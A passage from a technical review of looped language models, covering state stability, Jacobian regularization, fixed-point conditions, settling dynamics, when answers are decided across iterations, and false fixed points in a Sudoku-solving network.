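Parcae's constraint prevents the state from exploding, which is a weaker property than settling. The trained Parcae model that Blayney and colleagues tested did settle, but by Buehlmaier's argument the constraint alone could not have ensured this. Training can also stabilize the full update without changing A much. When Buehlmaier trained a small network on a copying task, the radius of its full Jacobian on two test inputs fell from 0.84 to about 0.72, while the retained shares stayed near their starting value of 0.5.

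### Penalizing instability

Another approach is to penalize instability in the full update. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* does this with a training method called STARS. Yang, Han and colleagues developed it after finding that simpler designs gave either good answers or stable states, but not both for long.

The first experiments trained one-layer looped networks to add four-digit numbers using four iterations. Some networks normalized only the input to each part of the layer, as many language models do, so the running state could grow. These networks stayed accurate for a while beyond four iterations, then failed as the state drifted away. Others normalized the state each time a part's output was added to it. Their states stayed bounded, but accuracy fell sooner, and the states settled at points that gave wrong answers.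 The choice of normalization formula mattered little compared with its position.

Most simple remedies for instability failed. Placing separate layers before and after the repeated block had little effect, as did penalizing changes in the state between iterations. Training with a random number of iterations helped networks stay accurate for more iterations, but some networks then failed to learn the task at all.

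STARS combines random depths with a penalty on the Jacobian. At a randomly chosen iteration, the training program picks a random direction, measures how much the next iteration would stretch a tiny disturbance in that direction, and adds the square of this stretch to the loss. Repeating the measurement on the resulting direction, called power iteration, would gradually find the disturbance that dominates in the long run. Yang and colleagues use only one step because more steps take more compute and can disrupt training.

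STARS is presented as penalizing the spectral radius, but the single random direction it uses mostly measures how much the Jacobian stretches vectors on average. In that respect it resembles an earlier method for deep equilibrium models. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (2021) penalized the overall size of the Jacobian and found that the spectral radius fell as well. A moderate penalty gave better accuracy than a weaker or stronger one at every compute limit tested.

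On addition, a network trained with STARS stayed at 100% accuracy however long it ran, and its state converged to a fixed point. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Ouro 1.4B on 400,000 mathematics problems and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | 2 iterations | 4 iterations | 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ouro with ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
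| Ouro with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

With STARS, Ouro's accuracy fell by 8.6 points between four and eight iterations, compared with 17.5 points under ordinary fine-tuning. These accuracies do not establish whether Ouro's state now settles. Training with STARS took about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

Too strong a penalty also prevents learning. The addition network worked when the penalty made up 10% of the training objective. At 15% or 20%, its state still converged, but accuracy fell sharply. A block can reduce its Jacobian by responding less to the state, but if it responds too little, it can't do the task.

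### Three conditions for a useful fixed point

Labovich offers an explanation for why a loop can reach a stable state and still give a poor answer. A looped model can run for any number of iterations without getting worse only if it has a fixed point that attracts nearby states and depends on the input. The range of weights that gives both properties must also be broad enough for training to find.

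Models that receive the input only once have trouble with the second condition. A fixed point of such a model solves f(x) = x, a system with as many equations as unknowns. For almost all weights, the solutions are isolated points, just as two curves on a sheet of paper usually cross at separate points. The weights therefore determine the possible fixed points before any input arrives. The input sets only the starting state, which determines which fixed point the state approaches. Training can hardly teach the model to reach the right one, because the effect of a small change in the starting state shrinks exponentially as the state nears an attracting fixed point.

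With input injection, the fixed point changes with the input, so the state can stop depending on its initial value and still carry the information in the prompt.

This may explain much of the trade-off Yang and colleagues found, because their addition networks received the problem only once. Bounding the state made it converge, but only to one of a limited set of points. STARS could still succeed on addition because the next symbol in a sum is one of only a few, so a small set of points may be enough.

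The third condition, which Labovich calls geometry, concerns how the model injects the input. Let g be the slope of the mixture of state and input with respect to the state, and h the slope of a layer that reads this mixture. In the usual design (external recall), the mixture replaces the old state before the layer adds its change, so each iteration multiplies a disturbance by (1 + h)g. In internal recall, the old state carries over unchanged and only the layer reads the mixture, so the factor is 1 + hg. When h is close to zero, the factor for external recall is close to g, which can be small, while the factor for internal recall is close to 1. Internal recall is stable only if hg lies between −2 and 0, so g and h must have opposite signs.

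Labovich tested this on Sudoku networks that normalized only inside their layers. With internal recall, the state converged in none of 20 runs (five puzzles for each of four training setups). With external recall, it converged in 16 of 20.

Normalizing the state after each addition widens the stable range, because the normalization can shrink disturbances as well as the state. In one network, the full spectral radius at the converged states was 0.96. The radius rose to 5.59 when Labovich removed the normalization from the calculation but kept the same states. The best networks with this outer normalization beat the best without it by 13 points on hard Sudokus and 4.5 points on hard chess puzzles.

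Prairie and colleagues, by contrast, found that they did not need to normalize the state once they had constrained A. The two results are compatible, since normalizing the state and constraining A both limit how much of a disturbance survives an iteration. Labovich also found that higher learning rates increased the radius of the linear part. Among networks with external recall and no outer normalization, none with a radius above 1.1 solved any of the hard test problems.

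In Labovich's account, the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. One Sudoku network converged on four of five puzzles but solved none of the hard ones. The conditions also describe behavior only near a fixed point. They do not determine the size of its basin, the set of starting states from which iteration leads to it, so the model's starting state may lie outside the basin.

### The same task, different dynamics

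Two networks with the same design and training can behave differently if their weights start from different random numbers. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained fifteen toy networks, each with a latent state of 16 numbers. Each network had to classify a piece of evidence as positive or negative. In some trials the evidence disappeared partway through, so the network had to keep its decision without it. All fifteen reached an accuracy of 1.000 on new trials.

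Kim then gradually strengthened the evidence against a decision and followed the fixed point that represented it. Among ten networks trained with identical settings and different random seeds, there were four outcomes:

| Outcome | Networks | What happens to the fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | 5 | meets an unstable fixed point, and both disappear |
| Neimark–Sacker | 1 | remains but becomes unstable, and the state orbits |
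| Rigid | 1 | remains stable over the whole range tested |
| Monostable | 3 | the network has no second stable decision to compare |

The networks differed even though training penalized movement of the state and the linear part of each network had a radius of 0.90. Eight of the ten networks reached their final type by training step 250, well before the loss stopped falling. Changing the seed affected the type much more than changing how often the evidence disappeared.

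In the networks with a fold, the time to settle depends on how close a problem lies to the critical point at which the fixed point disappears. Let ε be the strength of the evidence minus its critical value. Near the fold, one direction is much slower than the rest, and the state's position u along it follows

u(t+1) = u(t) + gε + b u(t)²

where g and b are positive constants that Kim calculated from the trained network. (This g is unrelated to the slope in Labovich's formulas.)

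Just below the critical point, ε is negative and the map has fixed points where gε + bu² = 0. The stable one is u = −√(g|ε|/b), where the slope of the map is 1 − 2√(gb|ε|). Each iteration therefore removes a fraction 2√(gb|ε|) of the remaining distance to this point, so the settling time is proportional to 1/√|ε|.

Just above the critical point, there is nowhere to rest, but the state still slows down near u = 0, where it moves only gε per iteration. Treating iterations as continuous time, the time to get away from there is

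τ = ∫ du / (gε + bu²) from 0 to ∞ = π / (2√(gbε))

The time is again proportional to 1 over the square root of the distance to the critical point, so a problem at a quarter of the distance takes twice as long. With g = b = 1, a problem takes about 157 iterations at ε = 0.0001 and about 314 at ε = 0.000025. Kim measured an exponent of −0.4997 across seven networks with folds, close to the predicted −0.5.

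This slowing produces a long tail of slow problems. Suppose that problems' distances ε above the critical point are small and evenly spread. A problem takes more than N iterations only if its ε is smaller than a constant divided by N², so the fraction still unfinished after N iterations falls as 1/N². Kim's formula predicts that 1% of problems take more than ten times as long as the easiest, and in the seven networks, between 0.70% and 1.10% did.

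It also follows that a problem still unfinished after N iterations will take 2N on average, so the longer it has run, the longer we should expect it to continue. A budget based on the average problem would therefore be too small for the slow ones.

The law fails for the orbiting network because its fixed point never disappears, which leaves no narrow passage whose length could be calculated from ε. At the critical strength of evidence, a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches an absolute value of 1. With stronger evidence, the state circles the unstable fixed point about once every 42 iterations. The state began to escape only when the evidence was 29% stronger than the critical value. With weaker evidence, Kim saw no escape within 250,000 iterations.

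These toy networks make a yes-or-no decision from a single input token, and only one of the ten orbited. Kim suggests looking for the 1/N² tail in the iteration counts of larger looped models. The tail would depend on how the problems are distributed as well as on the network, so a different tail would not by itself rule out a fold.

### One slow oscillation can delay the rest

A state with a stable fixed point can still take a long time to settle if one part of it oscillates and fades slowly. Park and Rusch, in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, show that such a part passes its slowness on to everything it influences. A small example has two numbers, u and e:

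u(t+1) = −0.95 u(t)

e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + u(t)

Without u, e would halve at each iteration and fall from 1 to below 0.01 in 7 iterations. But u disturbs e at every iteration. Once the initial effects have faded, e is about −0.69 times u, so it changes sign at each iteration and shrinks by only 5%, and it would never converge if u did not shrink. If u also starts at 1, e takes 83 iterations to fall below 0.01 and stay there.

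In a language model, a token that settles slowly could delay later tokens in the same way, because influence passes only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Park and Rusch tested the mechanism in HRM and the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), a small puzzle-solving network that stops when its state nearly stops changing. They located fixed points that gave the correct solution and used the Jacobian there to find the slowest oscillation, which flipped back and forth in FPRM and was a slow spiral in HRM. When a normal run had come close to the fixed point, they halved or removed only the oscillating part of the state, a single time, and then let the network continue.

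The rest of the state responded almost exactly as the Jacobian predicted, with no constants fitted to the later run. Factoring out the slow oscillation reduced the median settling time from 218 to 162 layer passes (uses of a single layer) in FPRM and from 768 to 672 in HRM, so the oscillation causes some of the delay but not most of it. In FPRM, removing it did not change the decoded answer.

Reducing oscillations too early may lower accuracy, however. In another experiment on FPRM, the researchers halved the alternating part of every update from a chosen iteration onwards. Final accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points when they began before the answer had stabilized, but did not change when they began afterwards. The 5.9-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 13.1 points. As a control, they removed a similar amount of movement in a direction that did not oscillate,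 and accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which could have been chance. These results suggest that oscillation can contribute to the answer early in a run and only delay settling later.

Park and Rusch therefore redesigned the network so that certain rotations of its state cannot affect the answer. In their Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), each token's state consists of complex numbers, which can be pictured as arrows on a plane. Turning all of a token's arrows by the same angle turns its next state by that angle too, but changes nothing else in the computation, including the output. To decide whether the state has settled, the program finds the rotation that best aligns the new state with the old one and measures the remaining difference, so a state that is only rotating in this way counts as settled.

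QRR took a median of 122 layer passes to get close to a correct fixed point on very hard Sudokus, compared with 234 for FPRM and 1,032 for HRM. It solved 97.9% of the puzzles, compared with 91.5% for the published FPRM, and the two were about equally accurate on hard mazes. Each layer pass took about one and a half times as long in QRR as in FPRM, but the median run took 1.9 seconds, compared with 5.4 for FPRM.

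QRR learns different dynamics rather than turning the slow oscillations of older networks into harmless rotations. Its dynamics still include oscillations, but none dominates to the same degree. Factoring out QRR's slowest component reduced settling time only from 138 to 130 layer passes.

Unlike FPRM, QRR also has a momentum term, which carries part of each update into the next. Removing momentum from QRR lowered its accuracy on the Sudokus to 87.8%, and about a fifth of runs never met the stopping rule, but the rest stopped about as early as before. When momentum was added to FPRM's ordinary layers instead, the median run lasted 12,650 iterations. The early stopping therefore comes from the symmetric design, while momentum helps more runs meet the stopping rule.

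## When is the answer decided, and what do later iterations do?

A looped model's answer usually stops changing well before its latent state does. Olszowiec and colleagues tracked both in eight language models: four versions of Ouro, LoopUS, Parcae, Huginn and a retrofitted OLMo-2. They gave each model up to 300 prompts from each of several sets, including competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K), simple arithmetic, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. After a model generated its response, they went through the text again and decoded the latent state after every iteration to find the most likely next token. This requires no approximation in a looped model, because every iteration ends at the same place in the network.

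### Most tokens become final early

To measure settling, the researchers split the changes between successive states into thirds. They counted a token as settled if the average size of the changes in the last third was less than 0.25 times the average in the first third. This meant comparing the last five changes with the first five for Huginn, which ran for 16 iterations, and the last change with the first for Ouro, which ran for six.

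The decision iteration, by contrast, depends only on the top token. If the top token over six iterations is 7, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, the decision iteration is 3, even though 7 was also the top token at iteration 1. In the table, the settled shares are ranges over three prompt sets, and the other percentages are averages.

| Model | Iterations run | Tokens whose state settled | Answer tokens final at iteration 1 | Output change after the decision |
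|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 10–19% | 80% | 77% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 40–62% | 76% | 73% |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 93–96% | 89% | 82% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 86–92% | 85% | 80% |
| LoopUS | 20 | 100% | 33% | 35% |
| Parcae | 8 | 100% | 88% | 86% |
| Huginn | 16 | 98–99% | 33% | 46% |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 16 | 100% | 88% | 88% |

In the three models with input injection, 98 to 100% of tokens settled. The low figure for Ouro-1.4B agrees with Blayney and colleagues' finding that its state keeps moving. The high figure for Ouro-2.6B does not show that it reaches a fixed point, because the test only requires movements to become much smaller, and small movements can still add up.

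In six of the eight models, 76 to 89% of answer tokens were final at the first iteration, and on most prompt sets 90% were final by the second or third. In LoopUS, the share rose from 33% at the first iteration to 96% at the second. Only Huginn's answer tokens settled gradually, with 90% final between iterations 8 and 11. Its top token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times on average.

Huginn is slow partly because each of its iterations uses few layers. By iterations 8 to 11 it has used 36 to 48 layers, including its prelude and coda, which is no more than the larger Ouro models use in their first iteration. Layer counts don't explain everything, since the retrofitted OLMo-2 decides most tokens after 14 layers. Starting from pretrained weights may help it. The retrofitted OLMo-2 and Parcae are also base models without instruction tuning, and they often repeat themselves, at least on safety prompts. Repeated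 text is easy to predict, so it could raise their share of early decisions.

### The output keeps changing after the decision

In the six models that decide early, 73 to 88% of the change in the output distribution came after the decision iteration. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a token that is final at the first iteration counts as 100% by definition. The gap between the top two tokens also kept growing, which is more informative because it shows that later iterations mostly made the model more confident in a choice it had already reached.

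*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) explains how scores can keep changing without changing the answer. Whether one candidate stays ahead of another depends on the difference between the changes in their scores. Suppose one leads by 2 points and the next iteration changes each score by 3. If both scores rise, the lead is still 2, and if the leader's score rises while its rival's falls, the lead grows. The order reverses only if the leader's score falls while its rival's rises. In Huginn and Ouro-1.4B, taking account of the direction of each change and which rival it affected let Luo and Yu prove the answer safe from later changes earlier, by 22.5 to 34.4% of the total depth, than removing the movement shared by all scores did alone. They calculated this from completed runs, so it explains why answers last but does not give a rule for stopping.

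Later iterations can also change which token is most probable. *UpLoop* (2026) describes a looped model made from a pretrained one. Over three iterations, the average probability of the model's top token rose from 18% to 23% and then 44%, but the third iteration still replaced some of the earlier top tokens.

Ouro and LoopUS have halting heads, which output a probability of stopping after each iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the first iteration from which this probability stayed above 0.5. In the four Ouro models, the answer was decided, on average, between iterations 1.4 and 1.8, but the head did not reach the threshold until iteration 4.7 to 5.9, a delay of 3.2 to 4.1 iterations. In LoopUS, the answer was decided at iteration 2.1 on average, and the head reached the threshold at iteration 18.7 of 20.

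These delays depend partly on the test. A signal at the fifth or sixth iteration is outside the range Ouro was trained on, and an exit rule with a lower threshold would stop sooner. The comparison also puts the heads at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the decision iteration is identified using later iterations, which the heads don't have access to when they signal an exit.

### Which iteration reads the prompt best

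The decision iteration doesn't depend on whether the chosen token is right. To test accuracy, Olszowiec and colleagues measured how often each iteration predicted the next token within the prompt, where the true token is known. The table shows accuracy averaged over five prompt sets and the range of iterations that scored best on individual sets.

| Model | First iteration | Best iteration | Last iteration | Where the best falls |
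|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 53.4% | 60.5% | 58.0% | 3–4 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 48.4% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 1–5 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 56.1% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 4 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 47.6% | 48.6% | 45.2% | 1–4 |
| LoopUS | 24.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 2–12 |
| Parcae | 36.8% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 2–8 |
| Huginn | 45.4% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 8–16 |
| Retrofitted OLMo-2 | 43.7% | 45.5% | 45.3% | 2–7 |

The two base Ouro models were most accurate at or near their training depth of four iterations, and their accuracy fell when they ran for longer. The models with input injection improved and then levelled off, with Huginn making 95% of its gain by iterations 8 to 10. In the Thinking models, the last iteration was less accurate than the first, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Their later iterations may still be useful for generating solutions, because reasoning training may have adapted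 those iterations to the models' own reasoning text, and the test uses only text the models didn't write.

For 3 to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier iteration predicted the right token but the last one did not. These correct predictions were hard to identify, and a majority vote over all iterations was never more accurate than the best single iteration.

A further test suggests that later iterations can find information as well as sharpen a choice. The researchers used prompts that state the answer to a question before asking it, and measured how much attention the last prompt token gave the stated answer in the final layer of the repeated block. After one iteration, the stated answer received no more attention in any model than it would if attention were spread evenly. By the third iteration, attention to it in Ouro-1.4B had grown to 16 times its initial level, about twice the even share.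 Huginn reached a similar level more gradually. Attention stayed at the even share in Parcae and the retrofitted OLMo-2, and fell to 1% of that share in LoopUS.

### Early tokens and unsolved problems

On GSM8K, 85% of Ouro-1.4B's answer tokens are final at the first iteration. But *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026) reports that the model solves only 44% of a sample of 200 problems when it generates whole solutions with one iteration per token. It solves 79.5% with two iterations and about the same with three or four. The gain from a second iteration is larger on harder mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scores 19.0 on OlympiadBench with one iteration and 68.6 with two.

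Not all of this gain comes from reasoning. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) notes that Ouro's accuracy jumps at the second iteration on every benchmark, including tests of commonsense and general knowledge, so the first iteration's output may simply be weak. Still, many solutions can be wrong when a high share of decisions are made early.

Easy tokens account for much of the discrepancy. In a written solution, many tokens complete a familiar phrase or copy a number from the problem, and fewer give the result of a calculation or determine the next step. If 90 of 100 tokens are final at the first iteration and the other 10 at the sixth, the average decision iteration is 1.5, even though the final answer may depend on those 10 tokens.

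In *Late Entry in Looped Language Models*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B and generated GSM8K solutions with all four iterations. The model gave its chosen token a probability of at least 95% at 68% of positions, and less than 50% at 6%. They then replayed the same text with a shortened computation that used two iterations for each new token. The choices at the confident positions agreed almost perfectly with the originals, but only 83% agreed at the uncertain 6% of positions.

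Small disagreements can matter when the model continues from its own text. In another test, Jin and colleagues stopped every token after two iterations. On replayed text, this version chose the same token as the full model 95.4% of the time. When it generated its own solutions, it solved 74.9% of the problems, compared with about 87% for the full model. Some disagreements only change the wording, but a wrong number can make the rest of the solution wrong.

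Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, looked for tokens of this kind in Huginn by tracking the margin between the final top-ranked token and its closest competitor over 32 iterations. At about 11% of positions, which they call hard tokens, the margin peaked and then shrank by more than a set amount. Hard tokens were often numbers, arithmetic operators, punctuation or words such as "So", and they were more common in incorrect solutions.

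To test how much hard tokens matter, Yu and colleagues replaced up to five tokens in each correct solution with other likely candidates. Replacing hard tokens made 52.9% of the solutions wrong, compared with 31.3% for easy ones. But they left the rest of the text unchanged, so a replacement could change the score only by altering the final answer or the wording around it. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether hard tokens steer the reasoning.

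Their test of late changes is more useful, because Huginn continued generating after each replacement. At 2 to 3% of positions, the final token had not ranked first throughout the second half of the run. The researchers replaced it with the token that had most often ranked first. This made 23.9% of correct solutions wrong and corrected 9.9% of incorrect ones, which suggests that late changes help more often than they harm. The advantage may be small in absolute terms, because Huginn solves only about a third of these problems, so it has fewer correct solutions to lose than incorrect ones to fix.

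### Later iterations also serve later tokens

A token's later iterations can be useful even if they never change its own prediction, because the tokens after it attend to the keys and values stored at those iterations. If a token stops early, it has no keys and values for them to attend to at the iterations it skipped.

Jin and colleagues separated these two roles by fine-tuning Ouro-2.6B so that a new token could skip its early iterations. The new token went straight into the last ones, where it could read the keys and values that earlier tokens had stored over all four iterations. Each version in this table used two iterations to predict a new token:

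| Iterations used for the new token | What it could read from earlier tokens | Same token as the full model | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| first two | keys and values from two iterations | 95.4% | 74.9% |
| last two | keys and values from four iterations | 98.4% | 85.3% |

A single iteration that read four-iteration keys and values agreed with the full model 96.2% of the time, more often than two iterations that read two-iteration keys and values. In this model, then, a new token gets much of the benefit of later iterations through the tokens before it. The method shortens the wait for each token but doesn't remove the work, because every token must still complete all four iterations afterwards to fill in its keys and values. It also depends on the fine-tuning, since going straight into the last iteration in the released Ouro-2.6B gave the full model's token only 75% of the time.

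*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* cites a related test by Zhu and colleagues on the original Ouro-1.4B. When the model kept only the keys and values from the last iteration, its accuracy barely changed. When it kept only those from the first, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.9% to 18.7%. The last-iteration result conflicts with earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, in which Ouro's accuracy collapsed when it kept only the last iteration's keys and values. This conflict doesn't affect the first-iteration result.

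Some methods speed up generation by using early predictions without relying on them completely. *LoopAhead* (2026) drafts several future tokens from early-iteration states and uses deeper iterations to guide the drafting. In Jin and colleagues' tests, where all four iterations were run to check every drafted token, the method made Ouro-2.6B generate text 2.4 to 3.3 times as fast.

### Why a settled state hides earlier work

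Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, studied tasks that need a sequence of dependent calculations. In one of them, a small looped network reads a series of rearrangements of four objects and must output, at each position, the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. The correct output at each position is known, so the researchers could see how far the network had got after each iteration.

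Two common ways of studying looped models are to leave out an iteration and see whether the answer changes, and to compare what successive iterations do. Once the state has reached a fixed point, neither method shows how the network reached its answer. If this happens at iteration 12 of 20, leaving out iterations 15 and 16 gives the same final state. The Jacobian is also the same at every iteration after the twelfth, because it is computed at the same state. Both results would be the same whether the network found the answer in one iteration or built it up over twelve.

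The argument also holds approximately near a fixed point. If each of the last k iterations moves the state by at most ε, skipping them all changes the final state by at most kε.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the problem in 64 small networks that had all learned their tasks perfectly at the training lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%. But in all 50 networks that had solved enough examples to test, every solved example remained solved when an iteration was left out. Measures of similarity between iterations correlated only weakly with accuracy on longer inputs, with rank correlations of at most 0.32 in absolute value.

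They propose measuring convergence time instead, which applies the idea of the decision iteration to each position. For a solved input of length n, it is the first iteration from which the output at a given position keeps its final value. The way the slowest position's convergence time grows with n helps to identify the method:

| Method | 8 positions | 16 positions | 32 positions | 64 positions |
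|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortcut | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| parallel | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| serial, one position per iteration | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The 3 in the first row is an example, since a shortcut could take any constant number of iterations. A parallel method combines neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, so each iteration doubles the length of input covered. A serial method works through the positions in order. To check the measure, the researchers trained a network that received one new digit per iteration and so had to work serially. Its convergence time grew by exactly one iteration per digit.

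### A constant number of positions per iteration

Most of the networks that learned the rearrangement tasks used a serial method, although faster methods exist for some of them. The correct results spread from the start of the sequence at a nearly constant speed, v positions per iteration. The training budget largely set this speed. If training used T iterations for sequences of n positions, then

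v ≈ n / T

Networks trained with two iterations per position advanced 0.51 positions per iteration, and those trained with one iteration per position advanced 1.00. Networks trained with one iteration for every two positions advanced 2.00, and those with one for every four advanced 4.00. Across 23 networks, the speed v scaled as (n/T)^0.98, where n is the number of positions and T is the number of training iterations, so speed was nearly proportional to n/T.

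A network that solves 2 positions per iteration needs about 16 iterations to finish a sequence of 32. The result at position 10 becomes final at about iteration 5, and the result at position 20 at about iteration 10. If the run stops after 8 iterations, the first 16 results are right and the rest are unfinished. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small networks that advanced about 2 positions per iteration. Although the networks had trained on such sequences with only about 8 iterations, their average accuracy over all positions rose from 69% with 8 iterations to 97% with 16, then fell to 78% with 48. The researchers suggest stopping after n/v iterations, where n is the sequence length and v is the number of positions solved per iteration. This came close to the best possible accuracy in their tests.

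To check that these partial results take part in the computation, the researchers replaced the state at one position partway through a run and let the network continue. Later positions that were still unfinished became wrong, while those already solved stayed right. The boundary between the two groups moved along the sequence at the same speed v measured from the outputs. One network repaired the replaced position almost completely, but in the others the damage was nearly always permanent. Later iterations may therefore recompute a finished result or only carry it forward, depending on the network.

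Retraining provides further evidence that the budget sets the speed. Networks that advanced one position per iteration roughly doubled their speed when they were trained further with fewer iterations, in all four attempts. The law has limits, however. Networks that computed running parity never went slower than 1 to 1.5 positions per iteration, because attention can combine several digits as easily as one. On a harder set of rearrangements, networks whose budget called for 4 positions per iteration reached only about 2.5.

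Progress can also be uneven. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped networks to start at a node in a graph and follow eight links. In one network with eight iterations, the decoded position advanced mostly one node per iteration on some inputs and mostly two on others, then stayed at the target. A network with six iterations advanced at irregular speeds. Training scored only the final node, so it did not require regular progress. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, training scored every position.

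Wu and colleagues then showed that the state entering an iteration can control how far the network advances. They left the six-iteration network's weights unchanged and trained a linear map to adjust the state before one extra iteration. One version of the map made the network advance one node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it advance two in 98.2%.

### What reconciles early decisions with serial work

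The decision iteration and the convergence time are essentially the same measurement, but the findings from them differ greatly. In the example with 32 positions, only two results (6%) are final at the first iteration, and the average decision iteration is 8.5. In six of the eight language models, 76 to 89% of answer tokens are final at the first iteration.

The tasks differ in how much calculation remains to be done for each output. The small networks receive the whole sequence at once, and each result depends on every rearrangement before it, so the intermediate results have to pass from one iteration to the next. A language model that writes out its reasoning can pass intermediate results through the text. Once it has generated "7 × 6 = 42", it can use the 42 when adding 5. This spreads the serial work over many tokens, so each token needs only a small part of the calculation.

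Ouro's results fit this explanation. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* reports that Ouro solves 75 to 77% of GSM8K problems after two to four iterations when it writes out its reasoning. When it has to answer immediately, it solves 6.5% after one iteration, 20.0% after two and 23.0% after four. Four iterations don't make up for the missing written reasoning, even though most tokens in a written solution become final at the first iteration.

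Iterations also differ in size between models. Zhang and colleagues' networks repeat a block of two or four layers, whereas Ouro repeats 24 or 48, so a single iteration of Ouro can perform several calculations that each depend on the last. A token that becomes final at Ouro's first iteration may still have required such a sequence, which measuring once per iteration cannot detect.

No one has directly tested either explanation. A direct test would require measuring convergence time in a language model as the number of dependent calculations behind a single token increases. Zhang and colleagues left out Huginn and Ouro because differences in tokenization and answer format would confound the measurement, and their largest network has about 25 million parameters. It is therefore unknown whether the training budget also sets the speed of serial work in large language models.

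## Is the settled answer correct, and can extra iterations spoil it?

A looped model can settle on a wrong answer, or it can reach the right answer and then change it. Extra iterations may correct a wrong answer, but they also give the model more chances to abandon a right one.

### False fixed points

HRM, the puzzle network that runs for up to 16 segments, shows both failures. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, decoded its latent state after every segment on very hard Sudokus, of which it solves 55%. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, it usually drops to a fairly low level, stays flat for many segments, and then either falls to zero almost at once or never does. The average can be smooth because the error drops to zero at different segments on different puzzles. If it did so on a tenth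 of the puzzles at each segment, the average would fall in a straight line.

Ren and Liu plotted the path of the state along its first two principal components and distinguished four kinds of trajectory:

| Kind | What the state does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | reaches the right fixed point in the first few segments | right |
| Non-trivial success | lingers near one point for many segments, then leaps to the solution | right |
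| Trivial failure | wanders or oscillates without settling | wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | settles at a fixed point that decodes to a wrong grid | wrong |

They sorted the paths by eye and give no frequencies, so it is unclear how many of HRM's errors come from each kind of failure.

The fixed point in the last row is false. To see how false and true fixed points compete, Ren and Liu took a puzzle that HRM solves after a long delay and started the state at many points in the plotted plane. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when the state started near the true fixed point, but when it started near the false one, it stayed there for many segments or permanently. A clear boundary separated the two regions.

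HRM's updates are deterministic, so a state inside the basin of an attracting fixed point can never leave it. When HRM does escape what looks like a false fixed point, either the point must repel the state slowly in some direction, or the state may be moving through a narrow passage with no fixed point, like the one in Kim's toy networks, where it almost stops before moving on.

Ren and Liu suggest that false fixed points are local minima of a count of rule violations. For a decoded grid y, the count is

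E(y) = Σ max(0, n(d, u) − 1)

where n(d, u) is the number of times digit d appears in unit u, and the sum covers all nine digits and all 27 rows, columns and boxes. A row with three 5s and no other repeats adds 2. The count is zero only for a legal grid. Between the false fixed point and the true one, it rose slightly before falling to zero, so a method that accepted only changes that reduce conflicts would get stuck.

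Ren and Liu say it is premature to conclude that HRM minimizes this count. Their map covers a two-dimensional slice for one puzzle. Almost any plausible but wrong grid would also look like a local minimum, because correcting one wrong digit often means changing several others too.

### Does a sudden jump mean guessing?

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behavior resembles guessing more than reasoning, citing the sudden jumps and the benefit of extra attempts. They created extra attempts by relabeling the digits and by running ten versions of the network saved at different points in the second half of training. Relabeling, such as swapping all the 3s and 7s, gives an equivalent puzzle that HRM treats as new. They then chose the answer by a vote among the attempts that HRM's learned stopping rule halted in time.

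| HRM's training puzzles | One attempt | Ten saved versions | Relabelled puzzles | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very hard only | 55.0% | 64.2% | 73.2% | 85.4% |
| easier copies added | 59.9% | 79.3% | 78.4% | 96.9% |

The rise from 55.0% to 96.9% therefore comes from both more attempts and better training. None of the attempts used a new starting state. Ren and Liu found that disturbing the latent state directly usually made it incoherent.

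HRM cannot be guessing by filling in grids at random. A puzzle with 50 empty cells has 9 to the 50th power, or about 5 × 10^47, ways to fill them, and HRM has only 16 segments, so each attempt must use the puzzle's rules to eliminate nearly all of those possibilities.

A sudden jump does not rule out search either. A conventional Sudoku program can try a digit, work out the consequences, and go back when it finds a contradiction. The number of correct cells may not grow steadily, because a wrong early digit leads to errors in the cells that depend on it. Once the program picks the right digit, the rest may follow at once. The error curve also measures only the decoded output, so the latent state could improve while the decoded grid does not.

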